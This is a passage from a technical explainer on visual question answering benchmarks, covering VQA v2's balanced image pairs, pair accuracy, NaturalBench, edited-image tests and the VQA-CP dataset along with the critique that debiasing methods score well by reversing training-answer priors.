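Photographs were much harder to edit at the time, so Goyal and colleagues looked for a suitable second photograph in COCO instead. For each question in the 2015 dataset, they went through these steps:

1. They used an image-classification network to turn every photograph into a list of numbers, and selected the 24 photographs whose numbers were closest to those of the original.
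2. A worker saw these 24 photographs, the question and the original answer, and picked a photograph for which the question made sense but the answer was different.
3. Ten other workers answered the question for the new photograph, and their most common answer became the new answer.

A question made sense only if everything it assumed was true of the new photograph. For example, "What is the woman doing?" made sense only if the photograph showed a woman. Workers had to pass a test on this rule before they could take part.

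VQA v2 has 443,757 training questions and 214,354 validation questions, according to *Learning to Compose Dynamic Tree Structures for Visual Contexts* (2018). It also has about 453,000 test questions. Workers found no suitable photograph for about 135,000 questions, or 22% of the original dataset, and these stayed in VQA v2 without a partner. Since the 2015 training set had 248,349 questions, about 53,000 training questions must have no partner, which is 12% of the enlarged training set. For about 9% of questions, the new answer was the same as the old one, because the annotators disagreed with the worker who had chosen the photograph or because that worker had made a mistake.

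VQA v2 mostly repeats the questions of the 2015 dataset with new photographs, so the two datasets must have nearly the same mix of question openings. The answers in VQA v2 are much more varied. "Yes" and "no" are closer to equally common, and "baseball" is now slightly more common than "tennis" as the answer to "what sport" questions. Goyal and colleagues calculated the entropy of the answers within each question type, weighted the types by frequency, and found that the weighted average was 56% higher than in the 2015 dataset.

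### Why a question-only model still scores 44%

A question-only model gives the same answer to a question regardless of the photograph. If the two photographs in a pair have different correct answers, and each response is scored as either right or wrong, the model can be right about at most one, so its accuracy on such pairs can't exceed 50%. On yes/no pairs it scores exactly 50%, whether its answer is "yes" or "no". On a question such as "What color is the bus?" it may be wrong for both photographs.

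Yet Goyal and colleagues' question-only model scored 44.26% on the VQA v2 test set and 67.01% on its yes/no questions. They don't break these figures down, so the following explanation is an inference from how they built and scored the dataset. Three things could raise the yes/no score above 50%:

- Questions without a partner are often the easiest to guess. One of Goyal and colleagues' examples is "Is the woman flying?", for which COCO may contain no photograph with the answer "yes".
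- If both photographs in a pair have the same answer, a guess can be right twice.
- The scoring gives credit for minority answers. Suppose eight of ten annotators say "yes" for one photograph and eight say "no" for the other. Answering "yes" both times earns 1 and 0.60, an average of 80%.

A rough calculation suggests that the scoring matters most. Suppose 12% of the yes/no questions have no partner and a guesser gets 85% of these right. Another 8% belong to pairs with matching answers, and the guesser gets 75% of these right. It gets exactly half of the remaining 80% right. The total is 10.2 + 6 + 40, or about 56%, which leaves 11 points for partial credit. The 85% and 75% are assumptions, but 11 points is plausible because, in the 2015 dataset, always answering "yes" to yes/no questions scored 13 points more than the share of questions for which "yes" was the majority answer.

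The yes/no questions also account for most of the question-only model's overall score. Judging by the published results, they make up about 41% of the test set, so they contribute about 28 of the model's 44 points. It scored 31.55% on number questions and 27.37% on the rest.

### What balancing did to the scores

Goyal and colleagues trained several models on the old and the balanced data and tested them on the validation sets. The models included HieCoAtt, which gives different weights to the parts of the image and to the words of the question, and MCB, which won the 2016 competition. To separate the effect of balance from that of size, they also used a balanced training set about as large as the old one.

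| Training data | Test data | Always "yes" | Question-only | Basic network with image | HieCoAtt | MCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 27.38 | 48.21 | 54.40 | 57.09 | 60.36 |
| Old | Balanced | 24.04 | 41.40 | 47.56 | 50.31 | 54.22 |
| Balanced, same size as old | Balanced | 24.04 | 41.47 | 49.23 | 51.88 | 56.08 |
| Balanced, full | Balanced | 24.04 | 43.01 | 51.62 | 54.57 | 59.14 |

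MCB's accuracy was just over six points lower on the balanced test than on the old one. Goyal and colleagues conclude that such models had learned the old dataset's language priors. The breakdown by answer type supports this, since MCB's accuracy fell from 81.20% to 70.40% on yes/no questions but only from 51.19% to 47.90% on "other" questions. Some of the loss may instead come from the balanced test being visually harder, as Goyal and colleagues note, because models must also tell similar photographs apart. But that can't explain why the question-only model lost nearly seven points.

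When trained on the full balanced set, MCB recovered to 59.14%, but most of the recovery came from more data. Training on a balanced set of the old size raised its score by 1.86 points, and doubling the amount of data added another 3.06. The 1.86-point gain came entirely from yes/no and number questions, while accuracy on "other" questions fell slightly.

MCB's lead over the question-only model is a better sign of progress, and it grew from about 12 points on the old dataset to 16 on VQA v2. MCB's total score was slightly lower on VQA v2, but more of it depended on the image.

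Goyal and colleagues also used the workers' choices to train a model that explains its answers with counterexamples. For example, it might answer that a fire hydrant is red and then show a similar photograph with a hydrant of another colour. The model ranked the 24 candidate photographs, and the worker's choice was among its top five 43.39% of the time. Ranking the photographs by similarity to the original placed the worker's choice in the top five 42.84% of the time, so the model had learned very little about which differences change the answer.

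### Why pair accuracy is stricter

Pair accuracy is the share of pairs for which a model answers the question correctly for both images. After training on the old data, HieCoAtt had a pair accuracy of only 13.5% and gave the same answer for both images in 59.9% of pairs. Training on the balanced data raised its pair accuracy to 17.7% and reduced the share of identical answers to 49.4%.

If a model is right about a share *a* of the first images and a share *b* of the second ones, its pair accuracy must lie between these limits:

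$$\max(0,\ a+b-1)\ \le\ \text{pair accuracy}\ \le\ \min(a,b)$$

When both shares are 50%, pair accuracy can be anything from 0% to 50%. Three invented systems for yes/no questions show the difference:

| System | Ordinary accuracy | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the same answer to both images | 50% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin for each image | 50% | 25% |
| Gets both images right in half of the pairs and both wrong in the rest | 50% | 50% |

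Ordinary accuracy is the same for all three, but only the last system's answers depend on the images in a way that could be useful. (It also gets half of the pairs exactly backwards, so it is hardly reliable.)

Researchers continued to use pair accuracy on VQA v2. *Learning to Count Objects in Natural Images for Visual Question Answering* (2018) describes a component that helps a model count, and takes the measure from the team that won the 2017 VQA competition. Without the component, the model had an ordinary accuracy of 64.80% across all questions but a pair accuracy of 36.44%. On questions that start with "how many", adding the component raised ordinary accuracy from 51.69% to 57.03% and pair accuracy from 20.02% to 26.63%. The gain was at least as large on pairs, which is good evidence that the component improved counting and not just guessing.

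However, some of the gap between the two measures comes from the scoring. A pair counts as correct only if both answers get full marks, so an answer worth 0.90 in ordinary scoring fails the pair. If annotators disagree so much about either photograph that no answer gets full marks, no model can get the pair right. *Learning to Compose Dynamic Tree Structures for Visual Contexts* avoids this problem by using only pairs in which each photograph has an answer worth full marks. *Enhanced Textual Feature Extraction for Visual Question Answering* (2024) still reports pair accuracy on VQA v2 and also requires full marks for both answers.

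Balanced pairs can also be useful in training. In *Tips and Tricks for Visual Question Answering*, Teney, Anderson and colleagues (2017) describe the system that won the 2017 competition. They trained the network on small batches of examples and kept both members of each pair in the same batch. They reasoned that two examples with the same question but different answers would pull the network's settings in different directions. The shared question can't explain the different answers, so the idea is that the network has to use the images.

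### Priors that survive the pairing

Goyal and colleagues describe VQA v2 as significantly more balanced than its predecessor but not perfectly balanced. The pairing failed most often when the object was very small or the required answer was rare. For "What color is the banana?", workers had to find a similar photograph in which the banana wasn't yellow, and often there was none. Questions whose answer is almost always the same are the hardest to pair, so the method tends to leave the strongest priors in place. Goyal and colleagues thought that showing workers more than 24 photographs would help, but it would have cost more and still left some questions unpaired.

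Even perfect pairing wouldn't remove all priors. Suppose every "What sport is" question had one photograph of tennis and one of baseball. A guesser who always said "tennis" would be right half the time, far more often than if there were 20 equally common sports. A model with access to the images would only have to tell tennis from baseball. The training and test sets of VQA v2 still share patterns of this kind, so learning the usual answers continues to pay off. (VQA-CP, a later rearrangement of the data, makes the usual answers differ between the two sets.)

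The photographs in a pair can also differ in many ways unrelated to the question. Before VQA v2 existed, Zhang and colleagues predicted that pairs of real images would have coarser differences than pairs of edited clip art, making the photographs easier for a model to tell apart.

### Two images and two questions

*NaturalBench* (2024) extends the idea by combining two photographs with two questions. For yes/no questions, the answer to the first is "yes" for one photograph and "no" for the other, and these answers are reversed for the second. A model that ignores either the photographs or the questions gets at most two of the four answers right.

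The method needs much less human work than the one used for VQA v2. The researchers started with captioned photographs and looked for pairs that CLIP, a program that matches images with text, had confused. They then gave both captions to ChatGPT and asked for questions with different answers for the two photographs. Two people checked each answer, and the researchers kept it only if both agreed. The English part of the benchmark has 7,600 samples, of which 5,800 are yes/no and the rest multiple-choice.

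It reports four scores. Ordinary accuracy scores each answer separately. Question accuracy requires correct answers to a question for both images, image accuracy requires correct answers to both questions about an image, and group accuracy requires all four answers to be correct.

| Answers from | Ordinary | Question | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 |
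| BLIP-2 (smaller version) | 56.2 | 14.0 | 17.1 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 64.4 | 66.4 | 39.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 67.5 | 68.8 | 47.3 |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1 | 73.4 | 75.0 | 55.1 |
| People | 97.5 | 94.6 | 95.0 | 92.1 |

BLIP-2 is better than chance on single answers but worse than chance on the other three scores, because it repeats the same answer too often. The best model, o3, is 11 points behind people in ordinary accuracy and 37 points behind in group accuracy. The gap is wider in group accuracy partly because a small chance of error on each answer adds up over four answers.

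The design prevents guessing the answers from the text alone. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on half of the questions and answers without the photographs, and it did no better than chance on the other half.

They also tested whether models fail because they can't distinguish the two photographs or because they favour certain answers, such as "yes". For each question, they compared the probabilities a model gave the two possible answers and shifted the cutoff between them until the model answered differently for each photograph. Question accuracy rose from 65.0% to 94.0% for GPT-4o and from 38.6% to 86.2% for LLaVA-1.5, an older and weaker model. Both models evidently had much of the information they needed. But the adjustment relies on the fact that the two answers differ, which isn't available to a model in ordinary use, and it raises the score for random guessing from 25% to 50%. The gains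 therefore overstate what a fairer correction could achieve.

### Pairs made by editing photographs

Researchers can now use image generators to make balanced pairs of realistic images, as Zhang and colleagues did with clip art. For example, they can generate a picture of a blue banana instead of having to find one.

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, generated ordinary pictures of familiar things, then edited them to change the number of some part, such as by giving a rabbit four ears. They checked all 554 pairs by hand and asked the same multiple-choice question about both pictures in each pair. A guesser who always gave the usual number would get every ordinary picture right and every edited one wrong.

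| Answers from | Ordinary pictures | Edited pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

By the limits given earlier, Sonnet 5's pair accuracy must be between about 44% and 47.5%, although it was almost perfect on the ordinary pictures. The figures for people are majority votes of 25 annotators, so a single person might do slightly worse, but the edited pictures are clearly not hard to read. Across the 16 models, 77% of the wrong answers on the edited pictures gave the usual number. Models made this mistake much more often when a part was missing than when a part was added.

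In the main test, the models had to answer without extended reasoning. Letting four of them reason first raised their accuracy on edited pictures by only 3.8 points on average. Telling all 16 models that some pictures had unusual counts raised their average accuracy by 4.3 points.

These errors don't seem to come from a language prior in the usual sense. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the subject's name with a general word, such as "animal" instead of "parrot", accuracy hardly changed. The models apparently recognised the parrot in the picture and then gave the number of legs or wings that parrots normally have. A pair of images can reveal this bias, which a question-only test would miss.

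Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, used edited images for a wider range of questions, including ones about missing parts, altered logos and unusual colours. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on the original images to 46.7% on the edited ones, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. For both models, nearly all the wrong answers on edited images described what is normally true. However, the prompts drew attention to the normal answer before asking the question. Sun and colleagues call this a stress test, and the models might do better with neutral wording.

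They also tried enlarging the relevant part of the image. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by 11.8 points, but none of the six open models gained more than half a point, even with the more helpful of two kinds of close-up. Showing the original and edited images together helped seven of the eight models, and GPT-5 gained 7.8 points. Seeing both images makes the change easier to notice, so this task is easier than VQA v2's, where a model sees only one image at a time.

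Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, used 800 image pairs to test whether models look at an image again when they write that they will. They let a model reason about one image, added a sentence announcing another look, and replaced the image with its partner before the model continued. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking answered 88.8% of the questions correctly when it saw only the second image, but 34.1% after the switch. Its accuracy rose to 85.4% when a separate user message asked it to check the image again. The model could therefore detect the difference, but it usually relied on what it had already written. The experiment covers only open models, because closed ones don't let researchers replace an image partway through an answer.

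## Test sets whose usual answers differ from training

The training and test sets of VQA v2 still share the priors that survived the pairing, so a model can gain by memorising them. To address this, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, redivided the data to make VQA-CP ("changing priors"), in which the usual answers to each type of question differ between training and test. For "what sport" questions, for example, the most common answer is "tennis" in training and "baseball" in the test. They argue that a model should cope with this change if it answers from the image, but not if it has memorised the usual answers.

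This makes VQA-CP an out-of-distribution test, one built so that questions and answers go together differently than in training. Version 1 uses the questions of the 2015 dataset and version 2 those of VQA v2. The figures below are for version 2, which has about 438,000 training questions on 121,000 photographs and 220,000 test questions on 98,000 photographs. Both sets draw on the same pool of about 123,000 photographs, so most photographs must have questions in both. Agrawal and colleagues wanted to keep the images alike and change only which answers go with which questions.

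### How VQA-CP divides the questions

Agrawal and colleagues merged the training and validation questions of VQA v2, because the answers to its test questions aren't public. They then grouped the questions by type, using the 65 openings, and by correct answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong to the same group if both answers are "white", but not if the dog is black and the plate is white. They put each whole group in either the new training set or the new test set.

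A program assigns the groups in turn. It puts one group in the test set and notes which words in that group's opening and answer haven't yet occurred in training. It then looks for the unassigned group that covers most of the missing words and puts that group in training. The program stops when the test set has about a third of the questions, and all remaining groups go to training. Here is how it might divide four invented groups:

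| Opening | Answer | Questions | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| what color is the | black | 300 | Test |
| what color is the | white | 600 | Training |
| what color are the | white | 100 | Test |
| what color are the | black | 200 | Training |

The program puts the 300 questions about black things in the test set, so the training set must now include the words "what", "color", "is", "the" and "black". The 600 questions with the answer "white" cover all of these words except "black" and go to the training set. The 100 questions that open with "what color are the" then go to the test set, which leaves "are" and "black" missing from the training set. The last group covers both.

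A model trained on this data learns that the answer to "what color is the" is always "white", which is never correct in the test. It has seen "black" as an answer, but only to questions with a different opening. In the real dataset, unfamiliar words can't explain much of a model's failure. Excluding very common words such as "is", 99% of the words in the test questions also occur in training questions, and the 1,000 most common training answers cover about 96% of the test answers.

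The effect is stronger for yes/no questions because they have only two common answers. If the "yes" group for an opening goes to one set and the "no" group to the other, the usual answer in the test set is the opposite of the usual answer in training.

### How far the scores fell

Agrawal and colleagues trained and tested the same models on both datasets, using the VQA v2 validation set for comparison. SAN, one of the models in the table, uses attention in two steps to find the relevant part of the image.

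| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-type prior | 32.06 | 8.76 | 23.30 |
| Question-only network | 43.01 | 15.95 | 27.06 |
| Basic network with image | 51.61 | 19.73 | 31.88 |
| NMN | 51.62 | 27.47 | 24.15 |
| SAN | 52.02 | 24.96 | 27.06 |
| MCB | 59.71 | 36.33 | 23.38 |

The per-type prior should score zero on VQA-CP, since no combination of question opening and answer occurs in both the training and test sets. It scores 8.76% because the metric gives partial credit for answers that only a minority of annotators gave.

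MCB's accuracy fell from 77.91% to 41.01% on yes/no questions, from 37.47% to 11.96% on number questions, and from 51.76% to 40.57% on "other" questions. Failing to understand the image doesn't by itself explain the yes/no result, because random guessing would be right about half the time. MCB must have been following a pattern that led it to the wrong answer.

The models also changed order, with SAN slightly ahead of NMN on VQA v2 but 2.5 points behind it on VQA-CP. This could mean that SAN relied more on language priors, but the evidence is weak because a gap of that size could easily depend on how the data was divided. When Agrawal and colleagues divided the data in three further ways, using different random seeds, SAN's score ranged from 22.69% to 26.07%. They didn't report NMN's scores on those divisions.

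These falls in accuracy show that models depend on the training answers, but they don't measure how much of a model's accuracy on VQA v2 came from ignoring the image. Models must also give answers that they have never seen with a particular question opening, which may be difficult even for a model that uses the image. And a model that combines evidence from the image with its training prior, as it should under Bayes' rule, will make more mistakes when the prior is wrong. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of benchmarks, therefore goes too far in stating that the falls "directly reveal the extent of shortcut learning".

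### Models designed to resist the prior

Agrawal and colleagues also proposed a model, GVQA, that separates finding the relevant part of the image from predicting the type of answer. For "What color is the dog?", one part of the model takes the question without its opening words, finds the dog, and identifies concepts such as "black" and "furry". Another part takes the whole question and predicts that the answer should be a colour. The model then selects the identified concept that is a colour, "black". For a yes/no question, it extracts the concept named in the question, such as "shorts", and checks whether the image contains it.

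GVQA, which builds on SAN, scored 31.30% on VQA-CP, compared with 24.96% for SAN. Nearly all of the gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 38.35% to 57.99%. Accuracy on "other" questions rose by only 0.4 points. On VQA v2, where priors remain useful, GVQA scored nearly four points lower than SAN.

Later methods changed the model's training rather than its design. They commonly add a question-only branch, a small network that learns the language priors so that the main model doesn't have to. *RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) uses this branch to multiply the main model's score for each answer by a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the question is "What color is the banana?" The branch has learned that "yellow" is likely and gives it a high number. If the banana is yellow, the combined prediction is already nearly right, so the main model learns little from the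 example. In the paper's illustration, the training loss falls from 0.22 to 0.06. If the banana is green, the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20, and the example has more influence on training. After training, the main model answers without the branch.

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, combine the two predictions more explicitly. They first train a model that sees only the question's type, and then train the main model together with it. In its basic form, their Learned-Mixin method computes

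$$\hat p = \text{softmax}\big(\log p + g(x)\,\log b\big)$$

Here *p* contains the main model's probabilities for the possible answers, and *b* contains the type-only model's. Softmax turns the result back into probabilities that add up to 1. The learned number *g(x)* can't be negative and determines how much weight the type-only model gets on example *x*.

Suppose the type-only model gives "white" a probability of 80% and "black" 20%, the main model is undecided between them, and *g(x)* is 1. The combined prediction is then also 80% "white" and 20% "black". If the correct answer is "white", the main model has little to correct. If it is "black", the loss is large, and the main model has to learn to recognise black things. In the test, it answers without the type-only model. (For VQA, Clark and colleagues apply the rule to each possible answer separately, as a choice between right and wrong.)

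With the weight *g(x)* fixed at 1, the method scored 39.93% on VQA-CP, barely above the 39.18% of the same main model with ordinary training. Learning the weight raised the score to 48.69%. The learned weight was 5.61 for the training question "How many animals?" with the usual answer, "2", but only 0.17 for "How many birds?" with the answer "17". Adding a penalty that stops the method from ignoring the type-only model raised the score further, to 52.05%. Clark and colleagues chose the strength of this penalty by looking at test results, which they call "an important caveat".

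The gains from RUBi were very uneven:

| Training method | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.46 | 42.85 | 12.81 | 43.20 |
| Same answer frequencies overall | 40.38 | 57.99 | 10.07 | 39.23 |
| Same answer frequencies within each type | 42.11 | 61.55 | 11.26 | 40.39 |
| RUBi | 47.11 | 68.65 | 20.28 | 43.18 |

The middle rows show simpler methods that Cadene and colleagues used for comparison. They sampled training questions so that all answers were equally common. Balancing the answers within each question type worked better than balancing them across the whole dataset, as one would expect if the priors depend on the type. RUBi did better still, but it gained nothing on "other" questions. Judging by published scores, about 29% of the test questions are yes/no, 15% are number and 56% are "other", so yes/no questions account for about 7.5 of the 8.65 points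 that RUBi added.

### The case against the published results

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* argues that most methods for VQA-CP exploited how the dataset was made. An out-of-distribution test should resemble a situation in which nobody knows how the new questions will differ from the old ones. But researchers know that in VQA-CP, the usual test answers for each question type are roughly the inverse of those in training. A system can therefore score well by learning which answers were common in training and avoiding them, without making better use of the image.

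Some methods make use of how the dataset was constructed. Learned-Mixin, for example, receives the same question types that Agrawal and colleagues used to divide the data. Others, such as RUBi, use the whole question but still discourage the main model from giving the answers that the question alone suggests. Teney and colleagues expect many of these methods to fail or need considerable changes if the bias came from elsewhere, such as the images.

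VQA-CP has no official validation set, so researchers commonly used the test set to choose settings and decide when to stop training. If developers keep whichever version scores best on the test set, even a method that isn't designed to reverse the usual answers can end up doing so.

A model that avoids answers that were common in training should do worse when those answers are correct. To check for this, researchers usually trained a second copy of the model on VQA v2 and tested it there. But answers in VQA v2 are more balanced, so the second copy has less of a prior to reverse and may behave much better than the one that scored high on VQA-CP.

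To measure this last effect, Teney and colleagues held out 8,000 of VQA-CP's training questions. These have the same usual answers as the rest of the training set, so they show how well the same model does when its priors still hold.

### Guessing the inverse

Teney and colleagues then built systems to exploit these weaknesses. The simplest uses only the question's opening, not the image. It draws an answer at random, weighting each one by the inverse of its frequency among the training answers for that opening. If 80% of those answers are "yes" and 20% are "no", the weights are 1/0.8 = 1.25 and 1/0.2 = 5, so the system answers "yes" 20% of the time and "no" 80% of the time. To avoid giving very rare answers too much weight, the researchers dropped those below a certain frequency, which left "1", "2" and "3" as the only number answers.

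Another system starts with an ordinary trained model and forbids whichever answer the model considers most likely, so that it always gives its second choice. The most realistic one adds a penalty during training. Each question appears once with its own image *V* and once with a random image *V′* from another question, and the model minimises

$$\text{loss} = L(Q, V, A) + \lambda\, P(A \mid Q, V')$$

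The first term is the usual training loss. The second is the probability that the model gives the correct answer *A* when it is given the wrong image. A model that relies on the question will often still give that answer, so the second term penalizes this reliance. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

| System | Test, all | Test, yes/no | Test, number | Test, other | Held-out training questions |
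|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses, training frequencies | 10.44 | 25.87 | 9.27 | 2.57 | 37.62 |
| Random guesses, inverse frequencies | 31.81 | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 | 24.35 |
| Ordinary model | 38.82 | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 | 64.73 |
| Ordinary model, top answer forbidden | 40.61 | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 | 30.90 |
| Random-image penalty, λ = 5 | 51.15 | 75.06 | 24.30 | 45.99 | 59.28 |
| Random-image penalty, λ = 12 | 55.37 | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 | 54.24 |

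The inverse guesses, which don't use the image, beat every published method in the comparison on both yes/no and number questions, even though those methods were designed to make models use the image. These two question types make up nearly half of the test. The best published scores were 72.78% on yes/no questions and 31.12% on number questions, both from versions of Learned-Mixin.

Forbidding the ordinary model's top answer nearly doubled its accuracy on yes/no questions and halved it on "other" questions. The restricted model still uses the image, but it corrects wrong yes/no answers mostly by switching to the opposite answer. On the held-out questions, where the model's first choice was usually correct, forbidding that choice reduced accuracy from 64.73% to 30.90%.

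The random-image penalty gave the best overall test score in the comparison, 55.37%, but the model trained with it was more than ten points less accurate than the ordinary model on the held-out questions. The usual check, retraining both models on VQA v2, would have largely concealed this. When Teney and colleagues did so, the penalty lowered accuracy by only 2.7 points.

The penalty is meant to encourage use of the image, but it also reverses the answers, probably because a yes/no question leaves only one alternative. If the usual training answer is "yes", the penalty trains the model to say "no" whenever the image doesn't clearly support "yes". In the test, where "no" is the usual answer, the model is then right even about images it can't interpret.

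*Overcoming Language Priors with Self-supervised Learning for Visual Question Answering* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, 2020) proposed the same idea as a serious remedy. It paired questions with random images and penalised the probability of the correct answer. It reported 57.59% on VQA-CP, compared with 49.50% for the best earlier method in its comparison, and described the penalty as a way to make models understand images better. That may be partly true, but either better understanding or reversed answers could raise the overall score.

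"Other" questions give a better idea of the real gain, because they have so many possible answers that a model rarely gets the right one just by avoiding the usual one. When Teney and colleagues trained and tested models on these questions alone, the random-image penalty with λ = 4 raised test accuracy from 45.96% to 47.95% and lowered held-out accuracy from 59.14% to 56.89%. The two-point test gain is slightly smaller than the held-out loss and far smaller than the 16.6-point overall gain with λ = 12.

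They also point out that a simple program can tell from a question, with more than 99% accuracy, whether it calls for yes/no, a number or something else. A system could therefore use inverse guesses for yes/no and number questions and a trained model for the rest. With the shares given above, it would score about 58% (0.29 × 83.25 + 0.15 × 49.30 + 0.56 × 47.95), despite guessing at random on 44% of the questions.

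### Recommendations and what remains useful

Teney and colleagues still consider VQA-CP useful and recommend several changes in how researchers use it:

- Test the same trained model, with the same settings, on the VQA-CP test set and on 8,000 questions held out from its training set.
- Concentrate on "other" questions, and if necessary train on those alone.
- Investigate where an improvement comes from. This includes tuning the baseline as carefully as the new method and checking that a stronger penalty has a stronger effect.
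- Average small differences over several training runs with different random starting points.

The held-out questions can't replace a proper out-of-distribution validation set, because they share the training priors. Some researchers have nevertheless found such questions adequate for choosing settings or deciding when to stop training. For future datasets, Teney and colleagues suggest several test sets with different kinds and degrees of change, so that a method can't succeed by preparing for a single known one. (Later test sets vary other cues, including ones in the image.)

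This critique does little to weaken the original finding. SAN and MCB existed before VQA-CP, so they were not designed around its reversed answers, and their drops in accuracy are good evidence that they depended on the usual training answers. A high score is much harder to interpret when a model's designers knew about the reversal, because it could come from better use of the image or from avoiding common answers. Accuracy on held-out questions helps distinguish the two.

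By this standard, a few methods seem to have made real but modest progress. On "other" questions alone, a method that trains on pairs of similar examples with different answers raised test accuracy from 43.33% to 44.70% and held-out accuracy from 54.74% to 56.10%. A model that only avoided common answers would have lost accuracy on the held-out questions. Another method, "unshuffling", gained 4.7 points on the test set and lost 0.8 on the held-out questions, though it works best when given the question types used to build VQA-CP. Teney helped develop both methods, so results from other groups would be more convincing.

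### VQA-CP in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use VQA-CP, mainly to test methods for reducing bias in fairly small VQA models. *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering* (2025) calls the two versions of VQA-CP the main benchmarks for studying bias in VQA models. *Overcoming Language Priors for Visual Question Answering Based on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports 71.33% on version 2 with LXMERT, a more powerful network than most earlier methods used. The idea has also spread to medical images. *Eliminating Language Bias for Medical Visual Question Answering with Counterfactual Contrastive Training*, by Wan, Teng and colleagues (2025), lists SLAKE-CP, a medical dataset with changed priors, among its data.

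*BayesVQA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares methods from 2018 to 2026. UpDn is the same kind of model as the ordinary one in Teney and colleagues' experiments, and PDGH is the strongest earlier method in the comparison.

| Method | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn (2018) | 39.74 | 42.27 | 11.93 | 46.05 |
| PDGH (2025) | 61.68 | 89.29 | 53.13 | 50.32 |
| BayesVQA (2026) | 62.08 | 89.69 | 55.88 | 49.66 |

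Between UpDn and BayesVQA, accuracy more than doubled on yes/no questions and more than quadrupled on number questions, but rose only 3.6 points on "other" questions. These make up more than half of the test, yet account for only about 2 of the 22 points gained overall. BayesVQA is only about four points ahead of the hypothetical system that guesses at random on 44% of the questions.

High yes/no and number scores don't necessarily mean that a model has less language bias and uses the image better, which is how Huang and colleagues interpret BayesVQA's results. Inverse guesses made without the image scored 83.25% on yes/no questions and 49.30% on number questions, so most of BayesVQA's advantage over UpDn could come from reversing the usual answers. The paper doesn't establish that this happens, but its results don't rule it out.

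Huang and colleagues used only some of the safeguards that Teney and colleagues recommended. They also tested BayesVQA on VQA v2, where it scored 60.09%, but this check can hide a reversal. They added VQA-CE, a test set with a broader range of misleading cues. On questions where those cues lead to the wrong answer, BayesVQA scored 33.12%, below all three rivals in the comparison. They also compared settings by their accuracy on VQA-CP, and the best one matches the headline score of 62.08%, which suggests that they chose it on the test set. They cite the 2020 critique, but as an example of methods that create new combinations of images and questions.

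Better networks seem to help more on "other" questions than most of these training methods do. In the same paper, LXMERT with ordinary training scored 56.52% on these questions, about six points above the best result in the table. Adding BayesVQA raised this to 61.67%, a larger gain than it gave UpDn.

Studies of current vision-language models tend to use other tests. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) uses two yes/no benchmarks to measure how strongly such models rely on language priors. It notes that VQA-CP changes the overall answer frequencies but doesn't pair individual questions with images that contradict the prior. A wrong answer therefore doesn't show whether the model followed a prior or misread the image.

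VQA-CP is also hard to use with current models because its test questions come from the public training and validation sets of VQA v2. Any model trained on those sets has already seen the questions with their answers, so the usual answers no longer differ between its training data and the test set.

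## Shortcuts that question openings do not show

Checks based on question openings, such as VQA-CP, can miss cues in the later words, the image or a combination of the two. For example, VQA v2 pairs a photograph containing a racket with the question "What sport field is in the background?" The correct answer is "soccer", but a question-only model answered "baseball" and two models that also received the image answered "tennis". The question's wording could explain "baseball", but the other two models probably also relied on the racket.

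### Words after the opening

In *An Empirical Study on the Language Modal in Visual Question Answering*, Peng and colleagues (2023) split each question into its opening and the remaining words, so "What color is the flower?" becomes "what color is" and "the flower". They trained six models on complete VQA v2 questions, then tested them with only one of the two parts. Every model except the question-only one also received the image.

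| Model | Complete question | Opening only | Later words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-only | 45.09 | 31.73 | 25.90 |
| UpDn | 65.56 | 40.78 | 37.32 |
| LXMERT | 64.51 | 40.24 | 42.23 |
| MCAN | 68.65 | 39.17 | 39.87 |

These results only weakly support the conclusion by Peng and colleagues that the later words contribute more to bias than the openings do. Three of the six models did better with the later words than with the openings, by two points or less. The question-only model did worse with the later words, scoring barely more than the 24% it would get by always answering "yes". All six models did better with the later words on VQA-CP, but that dataset is designed to make the openings misleading. A correct answer also isn't necessarily a sign of bias when the model has the image, since "red" is a sensible answer when the model is given "the flower" and a photograph of a red flower.

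The later words of a question can be about as useful as its opening to a model that guesses the answer without seeing the image. On VQA v2, such models scored 35.68% on complete questions when trained only on the later words, and 33.33% when trained only on the openings.

Peng and colleagues also changed the word order of questions by swapping their two parts ("the flower what color is?"), shuffling the words, or reversing them ("flower the is color what?"). Of the VQA v2 questions that MCAN had answered correctly, it still got 91.7% right after the swap and 80.4% after the reversal. This suggests that the models depend little on word order, but a person could also understand most of these questions. A stricter test would use questions such as "Is the dog behind the cat?", where exchanging two words changes the meaning.

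Training on swapped questions raised LXMERT's accuracy on VQA-CP from 43.29% to 53.66%, with almost no loss on VQA v2. Most of the gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 46.37% to 75.21%, while "other" questions gained less than two points. The question-only model also improved, from 21.37% to 27.80%, and better use of images can't explain that gain because the model doesn't see them. Changing the word order evidently weakens the link between question openings and answers, and that alone can raise a VQA-CP score.

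### Rare answers within a group of questions

On the GQA-OOD test set, Kervadec and colleagues score common and rare answers separately. They judge how common an answer is within each of GQA's finer question groups, so "red" can be a common answer for roses but a rare one for violets.

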